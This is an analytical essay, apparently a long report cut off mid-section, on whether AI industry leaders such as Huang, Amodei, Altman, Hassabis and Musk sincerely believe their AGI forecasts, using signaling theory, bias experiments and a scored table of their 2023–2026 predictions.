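Nobody can look up these probabilities, and people who argue about a particular act are mostly arguing about the 0.05, the chance that a salesman would do it. A critic who thinks a salesman would gladly hold back a product for the publicity might put that chance at 0.3. The ratio would then be only 1.3, and the act would be very weak evidence of sincerity.

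It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If the lab chief holds back a product and then gives a speech about it, the speech adds no evidence. The ratio of 8 only helps to distinguish a believer from a salesman. Someone whose belief is motivated holds it as firmly as anyone else, so he too might hold the product back with probability 0.4. The act therefore can't show whether his forecast was impartial or right.

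### Cheap talk and costly acts

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from such a statement. In the model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends a message about it. The receiver, who understands what the sender wants and allows for it, then chooses an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender in effect divides the possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. The message is more informative when their interests are closer.

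Suppose a lab chief knows when AGI will arrive, while investors know only that it will arrive within 20 years, with every date equally likely. Investors want to plan for the true date, but the lab chief wants them to plan for a date two years earlier. If they believed the exact dates he gave, he would subtract two years from the true date. They would learn to add two, he would subtract four, and soon investors could learn nothing from his exact dates.

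The lab chief can still say "soon" or "late" and be believed, provided that "soon" means anything up to 14 years and "late" means 14 to 20. Investors plan for the middle of the range they hear, which is 7 years for "soon" and 17 for "late". If the true answer is 14 years, he wants them to plan for 12, which is equally far from 7 and 17, so he has no reason to prefer either word. He does better by saying "soon" if the true answer is less than 14 and "late" if it is more, so he has no reason to mislead anyone. But if he wanted investors to plan for a date five or more years too early, "soon" would have to cover all 20 years, and they would learn nothing from it.

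MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024) describe two extremes. If both people want exactly the same thing, complete honesty is an equilibrium, meaning neither gains by departing from it. If one person's gain is always the other's loss, talk is no more informative than babbling.

Executives share some but not all of their audiences' interests. Amodei and a new investor both want Anthropic to succeed, but the investor also wants to pay a low price for the shares. Huang and an export official both want American industry to do well, but the official also has to think about what the Chinese army might do with the chips. The executives' statements therefore carry some information, though less than they would if both sides wanted the same thing.

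Crawford and Sobel assume that the speaker is better informed than the listener and that the listener knows which way the speaker is biased. Neither assumption holds very well for AGI. Lab heads see unreleased models, but they don't know when AGI will arrive either. Talk of AGI both helps and hurts Nvidia, so a listener can't be sure how much to correct for Huang's bias, or even in which direction.

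Lying is riskier in some settings than in others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, to verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but can't lie. Interviews are close to cheap talk. Company filings with securities regulators are further toward verifiable disclosure, because investors can sue over false statements in them.

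Acts can be more informative than words, as Michael Spence explained in his 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for a more productive worker, who spends 0.75 on it, but not for a less productive one, who would have to spend 1.5. Employers can then tell the workers apart by their education, even if it taught them nothing.

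Education works as a signal of ability because more able workers find it easier. If it were equally hard for everyone, it would not help employers tell workers apart, however hard it was. Holding back a powerful model can signal sincerity for a similar reason. Any lab that does it loses revenue, but a lab chief who thinks the model is dangerous also believes he is avoiding a disaster, so on balance he loses less by waiting than a chief who is only trying to sell the model.

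An expensive commitment is evidence only about the beliefs that make it worth making. Nvidia's huge purchase commitments to its suppliers would be reckless if Huang secretly expected demand for chips to collapse, so they are good evidence that he expects it to grow. They are poor evidence of whether he thinks AI is dangerous, because they would cost Nvidia much the same either way.

### Experiments on self-serving belief

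Outside the laboratory, it is hard to show that an interest has changed a belief, because people choose their side. Lawyers' predictions about their own cases favor their clients, but lawyers also choose whom to work for, as Spamann (2020) notes in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*. Experimenters remove this selection by assigning sides at random.

The best-known experiments use a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle in Texas. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the original 1993 experiment. The researchers gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the same case file and assigned each student the role of either the defendant or the plaintiff, an injured motorcyclist who wanted $100,000. They asked the students to guess what a judge had awarded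 and to say what settlement would be fair. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were $14,527 higher than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were $17,709 higher.

In 1995 the researchers varied when students learned their role, as Autor (2006) describes in his lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some learned it before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. All of them could earn a small bonus for an accurate guess, so they had a reason to be honest about what they expected. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review this research, much of it their own, in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, which suggests that people who already know their side interpret the file in its favor.

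Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a way to reduce the bias. They gave the case to 49 pairs of business students and asked about half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $4,676 in those pairs and $21,783 in the others. Of the pairs that listed weaknesses, 96 percent settled, compared with 65 percent of the rest. In the group's earlier research, telling people about the bias had not helped. People who had heard about it expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves. The two sides in the dispute over AGI regard each other in much the same way.

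Later results are more modest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their role in advance again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful. Stark and Milyavsky tested 468 law students and found that listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions but not in their opinions about fairness. They also cite a study in which the technique didn't work for practicing lawyers with real cases.

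Spamann's own experiment comes closer to a spokesman's job. His 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument, as counsel for one side or the other or as judges. They had no fee or client to protect, and most had spent 40 minutes or less on the case when he asked them who would win. Over half of the students who had argued for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued for the respondent. Some students first read a reminder that Spamann now wanted a neutral opinion, but it made no detectable difference.

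The prospect of persuading others can also make people more confident. In a 2019 paper, two economists gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of having finished in the top two of their group of four, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. Those told about the €15 gave an average estimate of 62.0 percent, and the others 57.8 percent. That difference is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant if one unusual participant is left out. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8 percent against 54.4 percent.

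The economists then gave people feedback that was sometimes wrong, which raised or lowered their confidence at random. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised listeners' estimates of the speaker by about a third of a point, so the self-deception helped speakers persuade others. In a separate experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people became more confident when they expected to have to persuade others, and that confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could look for information about their own performance, they tended to look where the news would be good.

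Persuasion is a large part of a chief executive's job, so there is probably some motivated belief on both sides of the AGI dispute. But these experiments can't show how many years to add to Amodei's timeline or how much danger to add to Huang's account, because the participants were in a different position. They had small sums or a course grade at stake, while Huang and Amodei have fortunes at stake and have been in their roles for years. The two executives also get feedback that the students didn't, since every new model is a partial test of their earlier statements.

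### What a motive does to a claim

Whether AGI is near depends on what AI models can do and how fast they are improving, not on who profits from the answer. Anyone who rejected every claim that profited its speaker would have to reject both Amodei's claim that AI is dangerous and Huang's claim that it isn't. Spamann makes the related point about his students that if two groups with the same facts make different predictions, at least one group must be wrong, but the difference doesn't show which.

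A motive does make a person's statement weaker evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disinterested expert would say "AGI within five years" with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Hearing her say it multiplies the odds by seven. A lab chief who needs money might say it with probability 0.9 either way, so hearing him say it should leave his listeners' odds unchanged. Some skeptics argue that a lab that would go bankrupt without AGI would always say that AGI was close. If they are right, its saying so isn't evidence for or against the claim.

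An interested speaker can give strong evidence by saying something that goes against his interest. If a lab chief's investors want to hear "next year" and he says ten years, that is a good reason to expect a longer wait. Amodei's remark that powerful AI could be much further away than two years is a mild example. Huang would have given similar evidence if he had admitted to Patel that selling chips to China carries a risk, but he avoided doing so.

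Motives matter less when the speaker gives an argument that other people can check. Amodei's reasoning from past progress is as good as the measurements behind it, and people with no shares in Anthropic can examine many of those. But he also says AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company. Outsiders have to take his word for some of it, so his stake in the answer matters more for that claim.

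### What each explanation predicts

Finance researchers have separated sincere optimism from self-interested optimism by comparing what the same people said or did in different settings. Stock analysts publish both recommendations to buy or sell a share and forecasts of the company's earnings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) argue that a sincere optimist will tend to be too positive in both, whereas a calculating analyst will recommend the share but give a more sober earnings forecast. They found a great deal of this calculating behavior. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes a similar tension between the rosy recommendations analysts publish for ordinary investors and the useful information they pass to fund managers through social networks.

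*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) uses the home purchases and sales of managers in securitized finance to test whether they knew in 2004 to 2006 that a housing crash was coming. A manager who foresaw the crash would have sold, or at least put off buying. On average the managers did neither, and some groups bought especially aggressively. Cheng says in the Tuck School of Business's *What the Bankers Knew* that there is little evidence that they anticipated the broad crash. Their incentives were bad and their products did enormous damage, but they seem to have believed in the housing market.

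Similar comparisons are possible for Huang and the lab chiefs.

| Evidence | Independent forecast | Strategic statement against belief | Motivated belief | Indifference to truth | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | Changes with the evidence, even at awkward moments | Changes with the audience or the company's needs | Responds quickly to welcome news and slowly to unwelcome news | Definitions and dates drift without explanation | Goes back to before the speaker had a stake |
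| Private statements | Match the public ones | Contradict the public ones | Match the public ones | Show no settled opinion | Match the public ones, including in early letters and emails |
| Filings and contracts | Consistent with interviews, in drier language | Plans and terms that assume something else | Consistent with interviews, with few provisions for being wrong | Nothing depends on the claim | Consistent with interviews from the company's early days |
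| Investment | Follows the forecast, with some insurance against error | Follows a different, private forecast | Follows the forecast, with too little insurance | Ignores the forecast | Follows the forecast from the start |
| Costly acts | Some, including ones that bring no reward | Few, unless publicity repays them | Some, mostly where the company also gains | Few | Some, such as leaving a good job to found or join the company |
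| Surveys and markets | Informed outsiders mostly agree | Insiders' anonymous answers differ from the official line | Insiders lean further than equally informed outsiders | No particular pattern | Insiders already differed from outsiders before they joined |

Private statements are the best way to catch people strategically making forecasts they don't believe, but they are nearly useless for detecting motivated belief, because people who have persuaded themselves will tell their friends what they tell reporters. Their reaction to bad news is more revealing, and so are the opinions of equally knowledgeable people who have nothing to gain. Selection, where the belief came before the financial interest, is easier to test because it requires only statements from before they had a stake. Even then, an early belief may have become firmer once money depended on it.

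Lawyers put cautious language into the filings of sincere and insincere companies alike, so a warning there that AGI may never arrive does little to distinguish between them. A contract that pays out only if AGI arrives by a certain date is better evidence, because somebody had to decide what those terms were worth.

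## Public forecasts from 2023 to 2026 and how they changed

AI executives have been publicly predicting when AGI will arrive for long enough that outsiders can check whether their forecasts change with the evidence or with their companies' interests.

The table lists the main forecasts by Huang, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. It also includes those of Elon Musk, whose predictions have often not come true by the dates he gave.

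| Speaker | Date | Audience | Forecast | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Nov 2023 | DealBook Summit, a business conference | Within five years | AI that does about as well as a normal person on tests of basic intelligence |
| Huang | Mar 2024 | Stanford economics conference | About five years | AI that does well on every test people can think of |
| Huang | Jan 2026 | No Priors, a technology podcast | "Someday", on "biblical scales" | "God AI", which masters language, genomes, proteins and physics |
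| Huang | Mar 2026 | Lex Fridman's podcast | "I think it's now" | Fridman's: AI that builds a company worth over $1 billion |
| Huang | Aug 2026 | Nvidia's investors | Already here "for many tasks" | None |
| Huang | Sep 2026 | X | "AGI has arrived" | None |
| Amodei | Aug 2023 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | Perhaps two or three years | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation |
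| Amodei | Oct 2024 | Essay readers | As early as 2026, perhaps much later | Powerful AI |
| Amodei | Jan 2025 | Interviewers | Two to three years | "Powerful capabilities" |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | The White House | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Powerful AI, slightly loosened |
| Amodei | Jan 2026 | Essay readers | Perhaps one to two years; very likely within a few | Powerful AI |
| Altman | Sep 2024 | Essay readers | Perhaps "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence, undefined |
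| Altman | Jan 2025 | Bloomberg | Probably before January 2029 | AGI, undefined |
| Altman | Sep 2025 | *Die Welt*, a German newspaper | By 2030 | AI that does things people can't |
| Hassabis | May 2023 | Business conference | A few years, perhaps a decade | Human-level cognitive abilities |
| Hassabis | Autumn 2024 | Interviewers | About ten years | All the cognitive abilities people have |
| Hassabis | Jan 2025 | Interviewers | Probably three to five years | The same |
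| Hassabis | Spring 2025 | Interviewers | Five to ten years | The same |
| Hassabis | Jan 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Even odds by 2030 | The same |
| Musk | Jul 2020 | *New York Times* | Under five years | AI vastly smarter than people |
| Musk | Mar 2024 | X | By the end of 2025 | AI smarter than any one person |
| Musk | Jan 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | AI smarter than any one person |

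### How far an honest date slips

Even an honest forecaster's date for AGI can keep moving later. Suppose that at the start of 2024 a forecaster is certain AGI will arrive within ten years and thinks it equally likely to arrive at any point in them. The middle of that range is the start of 2029. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2026, eight years are left and the middle moves to the start of 2030. The date is now a year later, although the forecaster has learned only that two years have passed without AGI.

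A simple measure of this is

slip rate = change in the expected date ÷ time between the two forecasts

The honest forecaster in the example has a slip rate of 0.5. Someone who names the same year every time has a rate of 0, and someone who always says "five years from now" has a rate of 1. A forecaster with a rate of 1 can still be honest if they think AGI depends on a breakthrough that is no more likely next year than it was last year. A high rate counts more against a speaker who claims to extrapolate a steady trend, as Amodei does, because the result they predict should then arrive roughly on schedule.

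### Huang's definitions

Huang's forecast date for AGI has moved closer. In November 2023 he predicted that AI would match a normal person on a set of tests within five years, according to Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats*. Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years* quotes him as saying that AI "can't reason yet", and he answered only "We'll see" when asked when it would.

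Four months later, at Stanford, Huang again said five years, but he raised the standard to passing "every single test that you can possibly imagine", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI could pass most human tests*. He wasn't sure that passing them all would amount to a humanlike mind. SIEPR, the Stanford institute that ran the conference, reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* that he said true AGI required people to know "what the definition of success is". So he was already saying that AGI depends on its definition two years before he announced that it had arrived.

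PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* reports that in January 2026 Huang discussed a much grander system, "God AI", on a podcast. He said it would come someday, on a scale he called biblical and then galactic. It would have supreme command of human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics, and he saw no researchers with any reasonable ability to build it. Two months later he told Fridman that AGI had arrived. The two statements don't contradict each other, since no well-educated adult has supreme command of genomes and physics either. But someone who heard only the first would get a very different idea of Huang's timeline from someone who heard only the second.

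In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman first describes an AI that can "essentially do your job", then narrows this to his $1 billion test. Huang asks whether the company has to be a good one. Fridman says no, and asks whether such an AI is five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. Huang answers that it is possible now, because Fridman "didn't say forever". He says an agent might make a simple app that a few billion people use for 50 cents before it goes out of business.

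Two billion people paying 50 cents each would generate $1 billion in sales for the app, but Fridman had asked what the company was worth. A minute later, Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Building and running Nvidia is Huang's job, so his answer implied that AI is nowhere close to meeting Fridman's original standard. His widely reported declaration about AGI applied to a company that might last a few months. TechSpot (2026) described this version of AGI as a momentary commercial threshold.

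Later in the conversation, Huang gave a reason for treating AGI so lightly, which is that he regards intelligence as a commodity. He said that about sixty people around him know more than he does in their own fields and are all "superhuman to me", yet he runs the company. He thinks character, determination and tolerance for pain matter more than intelligence. If he believes this, announcing AGI would be a small matter to him, and commercial interest isn't needed to explain his carelessness about its definition.

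Huang was just as dismissive with investors. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on August 26, the analyst Ben Reitzes said that OpenAI thought it could reach AGI by the end of the year, and asked how that would affect demand for chips. Huang replied that demand would rise further, that AI had already achieved AGI "for many tasks", and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He said the important thing was that AI was doing useful work and that more compute would produce more profit. Eleven days later, he posted that AGI had arrived.

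Huang changed his definition of AGI almost every time he spoke, and twice he gave none. The timing of his statements fits more than one explanation. The Fridman interview came out within days of Nvidia's annual developer conference, where he had said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 didn't use at least $250,000 worth of AI a year. The September post followed a real technical advance, but a customer had made it using Nvidia's chips, and Huang gave the number of chips in his post.

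Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, which weakens the theory that he was simply selling hardware. On the August call, it told investors that it expected revenue to grow by about 70 percent in its next financial year, demand to grow faster, and supply to remain short at least until the end of that year. Exciting one more customer was therefore worth little to Nvidia in the short run, but excitement could still help it raise prices, which it was about to do, and persuade suppliers to expand.

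Export sales explain Huang's announcement of AGI even less. Nvidia said on the same call that sales to China under US licenses had made up less than 1 percent of data center revenue that quarter, and that its outlook included no data center computing revenue from China. The announcement also weakens the case for selling chips there, which is some evidence that Huang wasn't calculating its effect on export policy.

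### From "pace yourselves" to "0%"

Huang's views on AI's dangers changed faster than his views on AGI. In the January podcast he asked whether chief executives who describe the end of the world to governments want rules that "suffocate startups". But he conceded that the pessimists had said "a lot of very sensible things", and complained mainly that gloom took up 90 percent of the discussion.

On September 14, President Trump phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference (Scribner 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Trump called fear of AI a hoax. Huang didn't repeat the word, according to Dina. He said that apocalyptic predictions had no scientific basis, and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. By September 18, CBS had released an excerpt in which Huang put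 the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero and said the industry should go as fast as it can, regardless of anyone else.

Dina's headline places the earlier advice in August, but the telephone call dates it to mid-September, so Huang's apparent reversal took about four days. That is very little time for new evidence about AI to change anyone's mind, but CBS had asked a different question, about the end of the world. Dina notes that Huang's first answer was about the quality of the evidence and his second was about a probability. In the CBS interview he also said that the industry would never ship products before they were ready. He seems to have kept roughly the same opinion and stated it much more strongly once the president had publicly taken his side.

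### The "super intelligence" renaming

On September 22, Trump said the government should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, according to Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026). He backed the idea with polls on social media. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) noted that the term already referred to still-hypothetical machines. An executive order soon directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in most official materials. Musk said his company SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*.

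Huang led the campaign among the chief executives. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*, describes him using the new term repeatedly on a White House panel. When he once said "AI" by mistake, he corrected himself and added, "I am going to get good at this." *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Trump favored industry self-regulation over government rules at the same gathering, on September 29. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, treats the new name as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation.

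The name change followed a political decision, not a technical result, and it makes old forecasts harder to score. When Altman wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, he meant something that didn't exist yet. If every current chatbot is "SI", what he predicted already existed when he wrote. The name is also hard to reconcile with Huang's insistence that AI is ordinary software.

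Still, he was openly learning to say the new words in front of an audience. This looks like the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described. It is poor evidence about whether he privately fears AI, because a chief executive who wanted the president's goodwill would have gone along with the name either way.

### Amodei's nearly steady forecast

In January 2026 Amodei reused the definition of powerful AI from his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, word for word, and said so. In 2023 he had told Patel that AI was two or three years from meeting a much lower standard, passing for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. The change of standard therefore hasn't made his forecasts easier to fulfill.

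How far Amodei's date has slipped depends on which of his statements one compares. His October 2024 essay gave 2026 as the earliest date. In January 2026 he summarized this as "as little as 1–2 years away" and offered it as his current view. Restating the range in January 2026 moved its end from October 2026 to January 2028. By this measure, the forecast slipped 15 months in 15 months, a slip rate of 1.

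On the other hand, in the same January essay he asks readers to imagine a country of geniuses appearing in about 2027, and Anthropic had named late 2026 or 2027 in March 2025. By this second comparison, the date hardly moved in ten months. It is the fairer comparison because it uses named years instead of a loose phrase. However, people remember the loose phrase, which will sound equally urgent whenever it is used.

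Anthropic has expressed different degrees of certainty about when powerful AI will arrive. In its submission to the White House on March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the submission, it wrote that it expected such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei had acknowledged that powerful AI could take much longer. The submission also stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning before January 2029.

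The submission's definition was also a little weaker than Amodei's. It required an AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners, while his required it to be smarter than them, and it left out his conditions about speed and the number of copies. These changes are small, and a company simplifying an essay for busy officials might make them innocently, but they all make powerful AI sound nearer or more certain.

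The forecast supported Anthropic's policy requests in the same document, which are more urgent if powerful AI is two years away than if it is ten. Anthropic asked the administration to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and to require more countries to sign agreements against smuggling. It also wanted the United States to build 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027. The government stopped the H20 sales the following month.

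Anthropic may have sharpened its wording for the White House, but the forecast predated the request. Amodei had published almost the same date five months earlier, before Trump won the election, and had repeated it in interviews in January.

Funding rounds are even less help in explaining Amodei's dates. Anthropic closed a $3.5 billion round three days before it sent the submission, but it announced large investments in November 2024, March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026. Anything Amodei said in that period therefore came within about three months of one, and never far from a new model. Since this would be true whenever he spoke, the timing can't show his reasons.

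### The winter of 2024–25

Three lab leaders shortened their timelines at about the same time. In November 2024, Altman said progress was continuing at its usual rate. In early January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and told Bloomberg it would probably arrive during Trump's term. Hassabis estimated in the autumn that AGI was about ten years away, but in January he said it was "probably three to five years away." Amodei said he was more confident than ever.

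Just before these statements, on December 20, OpenAI announced o3, a model it had trained to reason through problems step by step. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of math problems of which earlier models could solve hardly any, and that it beat specialists with doctorates on a test of hard science questions. This training method was new enough that developers could expect to improve it quickly.

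OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers, on January 21, 2025, and soon began raising a record sum from investors. Either the need for money or o3 could explain Altman's shorter timeline. But Hassabis shortened his timeline by more than the others did, and he works for Google, which pays for its AI out of its own profits. This is good evidence that the lab leaders were reacting to o3, though they may also have been reacting to one another.

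In January, the day before the Stargate announcement, Altman complained on X about hype, wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and wasn't about to deploy it, and told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold. He may have wanted to head off disappointment, but a pure salesman would not have said this just before the announcement.

Altman's definitions of AGI have been less reliable. OpenAI officially defines it as AI that surpasses people at most economically valuable work, but in January 2025 Altman referred instead to AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In August 2025, as many users were finding GPT-5 disappointing, he said that AGI was "not a super useful term". A year later, after GPT-6 Astra had impressed people, Brockman announced the AGI era, although TechSpot noted that Astra still trailed Anthropic's Claude on some tests. Altman is right that people mean different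 things by AGI, but it is harder to explain on principle why OpenAI dropped the word after a weak release and took it up again after a strong one.

Altman has not moved his dates later. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which means 2030 if it takes two thousand days and late 2032 if it takes three thousand. He published the essay nine days before OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round. By September 2025 he was saying that he would be very surprised if AI couldn't do things beyond human ability by 2030. His reversals on regulation followed political changes more closely than his timeline did.

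Hassabis has used the same definition of AGI throughout, but his forecasts have varied. In January 2025 he said AGI was three to five years away, and by March he was saying five to ten. No setback explains the change, and it brought Google no obvious gain. He was most likely answering off the cuff, and a shift of a few years between two interviews often doesn't reflect a change in belief. Over a longer period he has been steady. He has described DeepMind, which he co-founded in 2010, as a twenty-year project, and in January 2026 he gave even odds of AGI by 2030.

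### Musk's slipping dates

Musk said in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he said this would happen by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. Between the last two forecasts, his predicted date moved one to two years later in 22 months, a slip rate of about 0.5 to 1.1.

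By 2024 Musk had a commercial interest in predicting AGI soon. He had founded his own AI lab, xAI, the year before, and it raised $6 billion two months after his March forecast. But when he made his 2020 forecast, he had no lab to promote. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and meant the forecast as a warning. He made much the same mistake both times, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. His predictions about other technologies, including rockets, are habitually too early as well.

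### Forecasts that have come due

Several of these predictions are now old enough to score against what AI could do by December 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2023: AI matches a normal person on tests | November 2028 | Came true early |
| Amodei, 2023: AI seems well educated for an hour | August 2026 | Came true |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code, then nearly all | September 2025 and March 2026 | Too early, though closer inside the labs |
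| Altman, 2025: AI finds new insights | End of 2026 | Came true |
| Anthropic, 2025: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Partly true, with a few months left |
| Musk, 2020 and 2024: AI smarter than people | 2025 | Failed both times |
| Hassabis: AGI | About 2030 | Not yet due |

Huang's record is better than his reputation for hype suggests, and when he had something definite to predict, he tended to be too cautious. AI passed most ordinary exams well within the five years he had predicted. In November 2023 he wouldn't put a date on reasoning, which arrived in September 2024 when OpenAI released o1, the predecessor of o3. At Stanford he had predicted that future systems would think through problems over longer periods, and within six months they did.

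Amodei's worst miss was about programming, where he was right about the direction but wrong by a year or more about the speed. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. Ten months later he wrote in an essay that AI was writing "much of the code at Anthropic", a much weaker claim about a single company. In October 2026 Google DeepMind still fell short of his forecast. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of changes, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026).

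His larger forecast has to be judged one part at a time. One condition for powerful AI was that it could prove unsolved mathematical theorems. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859 (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is more than most people would have required to meet the condition, and it also fulfills Altman's forecast of new insights.

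Nobody has yet shown a model that meets Amodei's whole definition. Models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but the definition also requires them to complete jobs lasting weeks, write extremely good novels, and outperform the best people at everything a remote worker does. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the March 2025 submission will have been right, and the firmer sentence on Anthropic's web page may be wrong by only a few months.

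### Accuracy and sincerity

A forecast can be correct even if the person who made it didn't believe it. Suppose two lab chiefs both predict powerful AI by 2027. One expects it, while the other privately expects it in 2040 but says 2027 because that appeals to his investors. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, both forecasts will have been correct, though the second only by luck.

Accuracy is weak evidence of sincerity, because a believer pays attention to the facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of a believer's forecasts come true and 40 percent of a salesman's do, because the salesman says the same thing whatever the facts. A forecast that comes true then multiplies the odds that the speaker is a believer by 1.5, and one that fails multiplies them by about 0.67. After one forecast, a reader who started at even odds would put the chance that the speaker is a believer at 60 percent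 if it came true and 40 percent if it failed. Settling the question would take many scored forecasts, and no lab chief has made enough.

Sincere forecasters can also be wrong, sometimes badly. In 2016 Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists could. He had nothing obvious to gain from a shortage of radiologists. Huang told Fridman that AI did become superhuman at reading images by about 2020, but that the number of radiologists still grew because hospitals could scan and treat more patients. Huang exaggerates how completely AI has taken over the reading of scans, but he is right that a forecast can be roughly correct about what a machine will do and quite wrong about the consequences. People who make such forecasts usually believe both parts.

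Almost nothing could prove Amodei's January forecast of one to two years wrong, because he allowed that powerful AI could take considerably longer. If by "a decent chance" he meant 40 percent, he thought a miss was more likely than not, so a miss in January 2028 would not count for much against him. He was more confident that powerful AI would arrive in the next few years, which he gave "a very strong chance", and he will have been wrong about that if it hasn't arrived by 2030 or so.

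## Private statements and internal data

An executive who only pretends to expect AGI still has to tell his co-founders how fast to hire and his board how long the money must last, and he will probably tell one of them what he really thinks. A gap between his public and private statements is therefore strong evidence that the public ones are strategic, because an honest forecaster has little reason to say one thing in public and another in private.

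A match between private and public statements is much weaker evidence than a contradiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators obtain a lab chief's complete correspondence. The probability that it contains a flat contradiction of his public forecast might be 0.02 if he is a believer, who could still have moments of doubt, and 0.5 if he is a salesman, who makes the forecast for commercial reasons. Finding a contradiction would multiply the odds that he is a salesman by 25. Finding none would multiply the odds that he is a believer by only about 2 (0.98 ÷ 0.5). If the investigators see only a handful of messages, finding no contradiction hardly changes the odds, because even a salesman would rarely contradict his forecast in so few.

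### What ExxonMobil knew

The standard example of such a gap comes from the oil industry. In 2015, journalists found internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning managers about global warming since 1977. Historians then analyzed the wording of these documents, and in 2023 *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, checked the numbers in them.

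Supran and his colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists for temperature forecasts. They found 16 projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, in seven internal memos and five published papers. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections. Supran and his colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019, using both warming per decade and warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trapped. They used the second measure so that a wrong guess about how much fuel people would burn would not count against a good climate model.

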